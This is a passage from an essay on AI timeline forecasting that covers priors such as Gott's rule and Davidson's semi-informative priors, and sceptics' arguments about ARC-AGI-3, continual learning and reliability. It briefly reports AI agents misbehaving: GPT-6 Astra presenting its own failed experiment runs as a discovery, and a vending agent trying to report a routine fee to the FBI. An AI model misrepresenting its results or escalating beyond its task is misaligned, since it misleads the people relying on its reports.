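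Progress can stay at a constant speed if the remaining problems get harder as quickly as effort grows. If each unit of progress takes twice as much effort as the last, and researchers double their effort every decade, they complete one unit a decade. But they can't keep this up for 1,000 years, since by then they would need more than 10²⁹ times their original effort. So anyone who expects steady progress for 1,000 years has to explain what keeps difficulty and effort in balance for that long.

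In his 2009 conversation with Aaronson, Yudkowsky asked whether a world that still lacked human-level AI after 5,000 years would have superconducting quantum computers the size of the Moon. Aaronson found this plausible, although he thought engineers would rather make the components smaller. Yudkowsky also found it odd to conclude that a hundred times as much work remained when people had been building serious computers for only about 65 years. Modern science is less than a thousand years old, so nobody knows how much a thousand years of it can accomplish.

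### What a surprise does to a forecast

Evidence that the original distance was wrong can move a forecast date much further than ten years of steady work can. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI is near, about 30 years away, and a 95% chance that it is far, about 3,000 years away. During the next decade, engineers build a program that she would have given a 40% chance of appearing if AI was near, but only 2% if it was far.

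The program is 20 times as likely if AI is near as if it is far. She therefore multiplies her odds by 20, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Her odds for "near" were 1 to 19 and become 20 to 19, which raises its probability from 5% to about 51%. Her median wait falls from 3,000 years to 30. Her average wait falls only by about half, from roughly 2,850 years to 1,480, so the average alone would not show how much her view of the next few decades had changed.

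If the program had not appeared, "near" would have fallen from 5% to about 3%. Before the decade began, she gave the program only a 3.9% chance of appearing. She should therefore expect her date to move slightly later in most decades and much earlier in an occasional one. After many decades of small changes, she may come to think that no decade could move it much.

Her starting probability also matters. If she had given "near" only 0.1%, the same program would have raised it to about 2%, and a second, independent surprise of the same strength would have raised it to 29%. If she had given it zero, no evidence could have raised it.

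How much a result should change the odds that transformative AI is near depends on how much likelier the result was if AI is near than if it is far off. Even an astonishing result should leave the odds unchanged if it was equally unlikely either way. People rarely write down such estimates in advance. Belkin, the machine-learning theorist who commented on Aaronson's 2023 post, recalled that in 2010 radically new methods seemed necessary, and that these might just as well have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. Anyone who believed this had strong reason to reconsider when existing methods turned out to achieve so much.

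The 2018 essay *Thoughts on short timelines* argues that if AI able to do any human intellectual task were less than ten years away, groundbreaking results should be appearing all the time. But at the end of 2018, more than two years after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, nothing comparable seemed to have followed. The essay puts the chance of such AI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

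The absence of breakthroughs was some evidence against a near date, but two years is a short period to judge from. The essay admits that the absence would mean little if progress were going to speed up shortly before transformative AI arrived. Its example of a groundbreaking result is a system that learns one game and can then play many others well. GPT-3, released in 2020, was not a game-playing system, but it could attempt translation, arithmetic and programming without separate training for each. Anyone who had lowered the probability of a near date for lack of breakthroughs then had to consider raising it again.

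Matthew, a reader of the essay, proposed settling the disagreement with bets on nearer events. He predicted that within a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write news articles that readers couldn't reliably tell from a journalist's. Language models have since done both. In a comment on Aaronson's 2023 post, Mark Srednicki, who saw no sign that superhuman AI was close, proposed testing whether an AI given only the necessary elementary facts could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Naming such tests beforehand prevents forecasters from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

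### Uncertainty in the exponent

A log-uniform prior is the usual way to express the uncertainty "in the exponent" that Aaronson claimed. It gives equal probability to each tenfold range of waiting times. If the wait is between 10 and 10,000 years, it has a one-in-three chance of falling in each of the ranges 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000 years. If the shortest possible wait is *a* years and the longest is *b*, the chance of a wait of at most *t* years is log(*t*/*a*) / log(*b*/*a*). For 50 years in this example, the chance is log(5) / log(1,000), or about 23%.

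| Shortest possible wait | Longest possible wait | Median wait | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 100 years | 42% |
| 10 years | 10,000 years | 316 years | 23% |
| 10 years | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 17% |
| 100 years | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 0% |
| 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 3,162 years | 0% |

Raising the longest wait from 10,000 to 100,000 years lowers the chance of AI within 50 years only from 23% to 17%, while raising the shortest wait from 10 to 100 years lowers it to zero. The table also contains two forecasts with a median of 1,000 years, one with a 17% chance of AI within 50 years and the other with no chance.

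Aaronson's range, like the last two in the table, assigned no probability to the next fifty years. In 2009, a forecaster could reasonably exclude a wait of one or two years by looking at existing programs, but excluding fifty years required knowing what fifty years of research could not do. A log-uniform distribution doesn't provide that knowledge, so the forecaster has to justify the shortest wait separately.

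### Gott's rule

Yudkowsky replied to Aaronson that a logarithmic prior implies a wait about as long as AI research had already lasted. This also requires assuming that we are looking at a random moment in the whole period, as the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott did in his rule for estimating how long things will last.

Let *E* be the number of years since AI research began and *T* the total number from its beginning to the arrival of human-level AI. If we are looking at a random moment, the fraction of the period already over, *E*/*T*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. AI arrives within the next *t* years if *T* is no greater than *E* + *t*, which means that *E*/*T* is at least *E*/(*E* + *t*). The chance of this is 1 − *E*/(*E* + *t*), so

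P(arrival within *t* years) = *t* / (*E* + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *E* gives a probability of one half, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. If AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, *E* was 53 in 2009. Gott's rule then gives a 16% chance of AI by 2019 and 49% by 2059, with a median of 2062. The chance of a wait longer than 3,000 years is under 2%.

A logarithmic prior alone does not give Yudkowsky's answer. Suppose someone in 2009 had a log-uniform prior for the total period, with an upper limit of 10,000 years, and only ruled out totals shorter than the 53 years that had already passed. The median total would be the square root of 53 × 10,000, or about 728 years, which leaves 675 years to wait. To get Yudkowsky's answer, we also have to assume that 2009 was a random moment in the total period. If the total were 10,000 years, a random moment would be very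 unlikely to fall in the first 53, so this assumption counts heavily against long totals.

Aaronson objected that a uniform prior over all exponents doesn't exist, since infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 100%. Yudkowsky answered that it was an "improper" prior. Mathematicians sometimes start from such priors when the evidence turns them into ordinary probabilities, as the random moment does here.

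Treating 2009 as a random moment is hard to defend. People may ask about the date of AI most often when machines have just done something impressive, and far more people may be asking near the end of the wait. One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about a related method, pointed out that if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, the median person lives one doubling before the end. If that number doubled every five years, drawing a random person instead of a random year would cut the median wait in 2009 from 53 years to five. The rule gives no basis for choosing between the two.

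The starting date is also open to dispute. Vassar, another of Aaronson's commenters, thought it reasonable to trace AI back to Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the 1640s. Starting in 1642 raises the median wait, as of 2009, to 367 years and lowers the chance of AI within a decade from 16% to under 3%. The rule also rests on the assumption that people will eventually succeed, so it would give a finite median wait even for a perpetual-motion machine.

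Gott's rule also doesn't account for anything researchers achieve short of AI itself. Its median date is the starting date plus twice the elapsed time, so each year without AI moves the date two years later, from 2062 as calculated in 2009 to 2096 in 2026. Yudkowsky noticed that if AI took another 50 years, then two days before it arrived, someone relying on this reasoning would absurdly still expect to wait about 100 years. The rule shows that the age of the field doesn't support a forecast of thousands of years, but we can't use it to judge how much a decade of progress should shorten a forecast.

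### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession leads to almost the same formula without assuming a random moment. Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen *N* days in a row. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The resulting probability is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if the person had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the first day.

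In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson first applies the rule to AI and then explains why it fails. He forecasts AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year of AI research as a trial, with 64 failures by 2020. The chance that the next year also fails is 65/66, the year after that 66/67, and so on. Multiplied over 16 years, these fractions cancel to 65/81, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20%. Gott's rule with 64 elapsed years also gives 20%.

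In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Davidson argues that a rule that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

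### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the trials but replaces the 50% with a more sensible chance of success in the first year. He describes a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and each year learns only how much effort went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. His method is meant to work out what this person should believe, before anyone considers what AI systems can do.

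The forecaster has to choose when serious research began, what counts as a trial, and how likely the first trial was to succeed. They also choose a number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures reduce the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method, gives an example in which the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance for the next trial falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson prefers a number between a half and one, and finds that the choice within this range makes little difference.

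If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in *N* and there is one virtual success, then after *E* years without AGI the chance of getting it within the next *t* years is *t* / (*E* + *N* − 1 + *t*). This is Gott's rule with *N* − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones, or 299 years for Davidson's central estimate of 1 in 300. On that estimate, the chance for a single year fell from 1 in 300 in 1956 to 1 in 364 after 64 years without AGI, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

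This formula shows that the mere failure to build AGI so far can account for only a little of a forecast of thousands of years. To have a median wait of about 3,000 years, a forecaster must have started with a chance of about 1 in 3,000 for the first year. By 2009, the 53 years without AGI would have lowered the yearly chance only to 1 in 3,053. Davidson draws the same conclusion about any forecast that puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Such a forecast depends mainly on having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. He thinks it would be hard to justify a first-year chance below 1 in 3,000. Aaronson could answer that researchers had also learned from the failures how hard the problem was. That would be a good reason for a longer forecast, but the person in isolation doesn't have that evidence.

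#### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson estimates the first-year chance from how long comparable projects took. He considers technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies under development in 2020 that could transform society, past technologies that did transform work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He lists 11 examples of the first kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. That alone would suggest a first-year chance of about 1 in 76, but a list of completed projects leaves out those that people abandoned or are still working on. Taking the groups together, he favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

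#### Counting effort instead of years

The method also allows for growth in research. A trial can be a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or in the computation used for the largest AI system so far, instead of a calendar year. Doubling the computation then counts as about 70 trials, whether it takes one year or ten. Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, so these definitions give more trials before 2036. He obtained the following chances of AGI by 2036.

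| One trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with research starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The 2000 start date is for people who think research could not have succeeded until computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Davidson combines the different versions, weighting them by his own judgement, and includes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimate of the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices that he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% for 2036.

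These numbers put the median later than 2100, so this is a long timeline. By Epoch AI's reading, the same forecast gives a 10% chance by about 2044. A forecaster can therefore consider AGI unlikely this century and still think there is a substantial chance of it within a couple of decades, a combination that Aaronson's range excluded.

#### Objections to the method

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there is no clear first trial and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson would presumably answer that one can estimate the chance over a longer period instead. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance in the first twenty years of research, they can work out the corresponding chance for a year or a month, and the forecast hardly depends on which of the two they use. This removes the problem of defining a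 trial, but the 10% is still a judgement.

Another objection is that the method should apply equally to other ambitious technologies. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gave the examples of mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. *Thoughts on short timelines* makes a similar objection to giving AGI a 10% chance within ten years out of ignorance. Anyone who does this should presumably give the same chance to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. With twenty such events, all independent, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 88%.

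Davidson's central figure for calendar years is easier to defend, because if each of twenty technologies has a 4% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance that at least one arrives is 56%. With a hundred technologies, it is 98%. How reasonable these results look depends on which technologies belong on the list, and the method doesn't determine that.

Davidson points out that nobody should expect the chance of success to be the same in every trial. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models AGI is very unlikely at first, then more likely, then slowly less likely again. After a few decades, the chance of success in the next trial is within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one.

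The method's most serious limitation is that it ignores what AI systems can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought the probabilities it gave for the next few years were too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. The same omission can make its probabilities too low when systems improve faster than people expected. The person in isolation might hear that computation had grown quickly, which would bring the date closer, but would never hear that a program had learned to write fluent prose. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point for people who do have such evidence.

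### When the decade argument holds

The decade argument is reasonable for someone who knows roughly how much work remains, has reason to expect steady progress, and has seen nothing in the past ten years that would have been much more likely if the goal were near. Voyager meets these conditions, but the distance to AI in 2009 was a guess, and ten years of results could show that it was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

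Aaronson's change of mind illustrates the difference. He stopped treating a few thousand years as a safe assumption, rather than subtracting some fifteen years of progress from that figure.

People with short timelines have to account for their surprises too. Someone who said in 2016 that transformative AI was ten years away, and says the same in 2026, has changed her forecast from 2026 to 2036. That may be a sensible response to slower progress than she expected, or to learning that the last part of the work is harder than it looked.

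Someone who still thinks transformative AI is thousands of years away should be able to say what she expected AI systems to do by now. If she would have thought today's systems unlikely to exist this soon, she can't justify keeping her forecast by saying that a decade or two is a tiny part of the wait. If she would have expected them, she should say which results in the next ten years would surprise her.

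## Do current AI systems lack something that scaling will not supply?

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Developers then train it further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions. Scaling, which means training with more text and computation, has improved these models a great deal, and most forecasters with short timelines assume that it will continue to. Many researchers who expect a longer wait think that language models lack some ability that people have and that scaling will not produce.

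Such an argument can't establish a long timeline by itself, because somebody might supply the missing ability next year. It also needs a reason to think that doing so will take decades.

### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system. He thinks they lack a good world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the result of an action before trying it. A child knows what will happen if she tips a full cup, even one she has never seen. LeCun argues that people rarely write such knowledge down, so a system that learns from text mostly learns how people describe the world. He wants networks to learn from video and other sensory data instead. This would still be deep learning, and according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral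 Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning.

If LeCun is right, language models should remain poor at tasks that require physical foresight, such as controlling a robot, however well they write. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026 on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic says the model beat most systems built specifically for robots and improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult. Still, LeCun's argument gave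 little reason to expect such a score to double from one version to the next.

LeCun could answer that these systems no longer learn from text alone, since developers also train them on images and reward them for completing tasks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten concluded that current systems are no longer language models in the original sense. If so, LeCun was right that text is not enough, but developers have added what was missing without starting over.

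### Chollet's tests

The software engineer François Chollet turned his scepticism into a test that others could run. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a machine trained for every known exam may still have very little intelligence.

His test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles helps little. Chollet therefore expected the test to stay hard for models that had simply been trained on more text.

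Chollet's ARC puzzles resisted larger language models for about five years. GPT-3 solved none of them, and in 2024 the much more capable GPT-4o solved about 5%. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 76%. Chollet had been right that larger models alone would not be enough, but OpenAI got this improvement by applying a new training method to an existing kind of model.

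ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, then looked for tasks that people still did much better than AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and says the next version would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory.

That version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple video games without instructions. According to *Schema* (2026), each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid, and players must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. In an earlier preview of six games, every level also introduced new mechanics, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Anyone can play 25 of the games, but ARC Prize holds back another 110 for official testing and competitions.

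The scoring method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rewards players who learn quickly. For each level the AI completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human needs by the number the AI takes, then squares the result. If people need 40 actions and the AI needs 80, it scores 25% for that level. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% overall, while people could solve every game. Squaring exaggerates the gap, because a system that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score only 1%.

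#### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The lower score used the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score used the Provider Adapter harness, which relies on OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

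OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

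The Standard harness score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is still relevant to what language models can learn, since people don't lose most of their train of thought between moves either. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. This suggests that much of what it lacked on the Standard harness was a way to keep track of its own work, which better software around the model could provide. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

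ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need. On the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that could only repeat what it had memorized should not have been able to do this in games it had never seen.

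However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which real situations often lack. But the designers chose tasks that existing systems did badly on, so the low initial scores were not a sign that progress would be slow, and most of the gap closed in about six months.

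### Learning on the job

Language models don't keep learning from experience as employees do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made this argument in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for tasks such as editing transcripts. The models did these tasks reasonably well, but he could not coach them to do better. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes became.

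This happens because developers normally stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. A user's corrections then last only as long as they remain in the conversation or in saved notes. Patel expected this to prevent firms from replacing many office workers. But he also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as people do, which was a short timeline despite the title of his essay.

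Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed continual learning among the abilities that AI agents lacked, and said that coding agents had been little help with an unusual program he was writing. By January 2026 he had changed his mind about coding agents. He had still written most of his code himself in November, but by December agents were writing about 80% of it, even though nobody had solved continual learning. His change of mind was about coding, not AGI, but his experience shows that an AI system may be able to do much of a job without an ability that seemed essential.

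Notes can replace some kinds of learning better than others. A note is enough to remind a model that a client wants short reports, but good judgment about design is much harder to write down. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model crammed so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a clean and simple one.

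Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether continual learning requires a new kind of system. Some cited the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that a system which first learns by imitating people can't later become a true continual learner. Others replied that models do learn continually during training, and that companies stop the process because each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and whatever it had learned would be lost when the developer released a new version a few months later. One reader added that an AI learning a hundred times more slowly than a person would be useless in an office, since colleagues would have to show it a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten. Nobody in the discussion had measurements to settle the question.

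Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees that continual learning is an unsolved problem, along with memory and consistent reasoning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He has a commercial interest in the subject and may be too optimistic, but his views are consistent, because researchers could soon solve a problem that is unsolved today.

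### The amount of data

Children learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many. If AI needs this much material to learn anything well, it will do badly wherever examples are scarce, as they are in new fields of science or inside a particular company. It may also run out of human writing to learn from.

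LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes of visual data reaching the brain every second. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text that the largest language models learn from. By this count, children need as much data as the models do, but of a different kind. The claim that AI needs much more data than people is therefore hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that it needs the data people get from their senses. But blind children also learn to talk, so sight can't fully explain how children learn language from so few words.

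A model that needed a lot of data for its original training may also need much less to learn a new task. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of data before it saw the games in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, but it then learned them in fewer actions than people needed. A company can also pay for the original training once and copy the result a million times, whereas every human doctor has to go to medical school. The need for data is a serious obstacle only if the original training doesn't prepare a model to learn quickly in the situations where people would want to use it. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that models can learn quickly in small games with fixed rules, but it doesn't show whether they can in a laboratory where each experiment takes a month.

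### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable because they learn statistical patterns and have no dependable way to represent facts or apply rules. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he recommended combining neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs work with explicit rules and facts. On this view, larger models will keep making confident errors, though perhaps fewer.

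Current AI models still make factual errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a knowledge test scored from −100 to +100, with wrong answers counting against a model. The best score in late 2026 was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and an unanswered question scores zero, a model could score 54 by answering every question and getting 23% wrong, or by answering only 54% of the questions and getting all of those right. The second model would be far easier to trust.

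Consistency is another problem. On a test of financial and other analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt. More likely, it nearly always gets some questions right and often fails on others. That would be better for its users, who could learn which questions to check.

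LeCun has argued that a system which writes one token after another will eventually go wrong, because each token carries some risk of error. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of making no mistakes is about 37% over 100 steps and less than one in 20,000 over 1,000. But the argument holds only if the system can't correct its mistakes. A programmer who makes an error on every page can still finish a working program if she tests it and fixes what fails. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, writing and testing code, and produced an operating system that runs on a laptop, which would not have been possible if errors could only accumulate.

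Karpathy makes a more convincing argument from his experience with self-driving cars. He says that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the previous one. Where mistakes are dangerous and hard to undo, a trustworthy product may therefore come many years after an impressive demonstration. Software is different because developers can test a program before anybody depends on it. Unreliability is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays in driving and medicine than in mathematics or programming.

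Marcus's proposed remedy also has some support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program without any neural network that solves 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the program scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. The paper is self-published and doesn't suggest giving up neural networks.

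Language models can also write symbolic programs. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in one of the games, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This is close to the combination that Marcus recommended, except that the language model wrote the symbolic part itself.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

A clean task has a clear goal and an easily checked answer, while a messy one has vague instructions, missing information and no agreed measure of success. Developers can reward a model automatically for solving clean tasks, so we should expect it to improve fastest on those. High scores on clean tasks may then be weak evidence of how well the model would do ordinary work.

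In 2025, several experiments tested this by giving AI agents a whole project to run. In one, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for $15. Later in the year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money on sales. But reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a version of the shop in their newsroom to give away much of its stock, including a games console.

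Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which each model runs a vending-machine business, starting with $500. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But the model's results varied widely, and in one run it treated the business as closed and tried to report the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The nonprofit Sage gave four agents a computer each and a shared chat, and asked them to raise money for charity. They raised about $2,000 in a month.

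These agents could do most individual steps, but they lost track of what they were doing or were too eager to please. All the models are now obsolete, so the experiments are better evidence of which abilities lag than of what AI can do in late 2026.

More recent tests use real paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, although some of the gain may have come from better software around the model. An agent that fails five projects out of six can't replace a freelancer, but the success rate had risen sixfold.

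Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but did not let them write enough text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

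*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models tested in a later round met the standard either. However, Epoch had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. If Epoch drops each task once a model masters it, the remaining test will always make AI look unable to do the job.

Progress has been faster where the rules are clear. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Models still do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, but they are improving at both. To support a long timeline, a sceptic would need evidence that progress on messy tasks is levelling off, and neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch's test provides it.

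It is also becoming harder to say what current AI systems lack. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard for AGI is matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He asked the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year with almost no help from him. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Whether anyone will pay for the newsletter is less clear, but would be a better test of the model.

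### How long would a missing idea take?

If the sceptics are right that human-level AI needs an idea nobody has had yet, how long might that idea take to arrive? *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait from how long ago the last comparable ideas arrived. It dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017, then applies Lindy's law, another name for Gott's rule. For an idea as important as the transformer, this gives a median wait of nine years from 2026, with a 25% chance of a wait of three years or less. For one as important as deep learning, the median is sixteen years and the 25% point is a little over five.

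The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea will take more than 27 years, and a 10% chance of more than 81. For an idea as important as deep learning, it gives a 25% chance of more than 48 years. The rule therefore leaves substantial room for a long timeline, but doesn't make one certain. Alexander treats its estimates as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI may soon help them.

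His list of past breakthroughs can support either side. The gaps between the later ones are short: seven years from deep learning to the transformer, five more to chatbots and two more to models that reason before answering. But 43 years separate the multi-layer networks of 1967 from modern deep learning. Recent advances also look larger to people who have just lived through them. A historian writing in 2100 might leave chatbots off the list, and would probably add some of the 1980s work on training neural networks.

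The argument also assumes that only one idea is missing. If human-level AI needs three independent ideas, each as hard to find as the transformer, the chance of finding all three within nine years is one in eight, and the median wait rises from nine years to about 35. This is probably the best technical argument for a long timeline, but it depends on the ideas being separate, and some of the proposed gaps overlap. For example, a system that learned continually from a few examples would need less data, could correct its own mistakes, and would probably cope better with messy work.

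#### Whether more money finds ideas sooner

Larger research budgets don't necessarily produce fundamental ideas sooner. Three people at the University of Toronto began the deep learning boom in 2012 with a network they trained on two video-game graphics cards. Chollet has argued that the present spending is harmful. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". His reasons were that leading companies had stopped publishing their research and that language models were attracting nearly all the attention and money.

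But the number of researchers who work on alternatives can grow even as their share of the field shrinks. If the field grows tenfold while their share falls from a half to a tenth, their number doubles. And even if Chollet is right, the delay is five or ten years, much less than a forecast of many decades requires.

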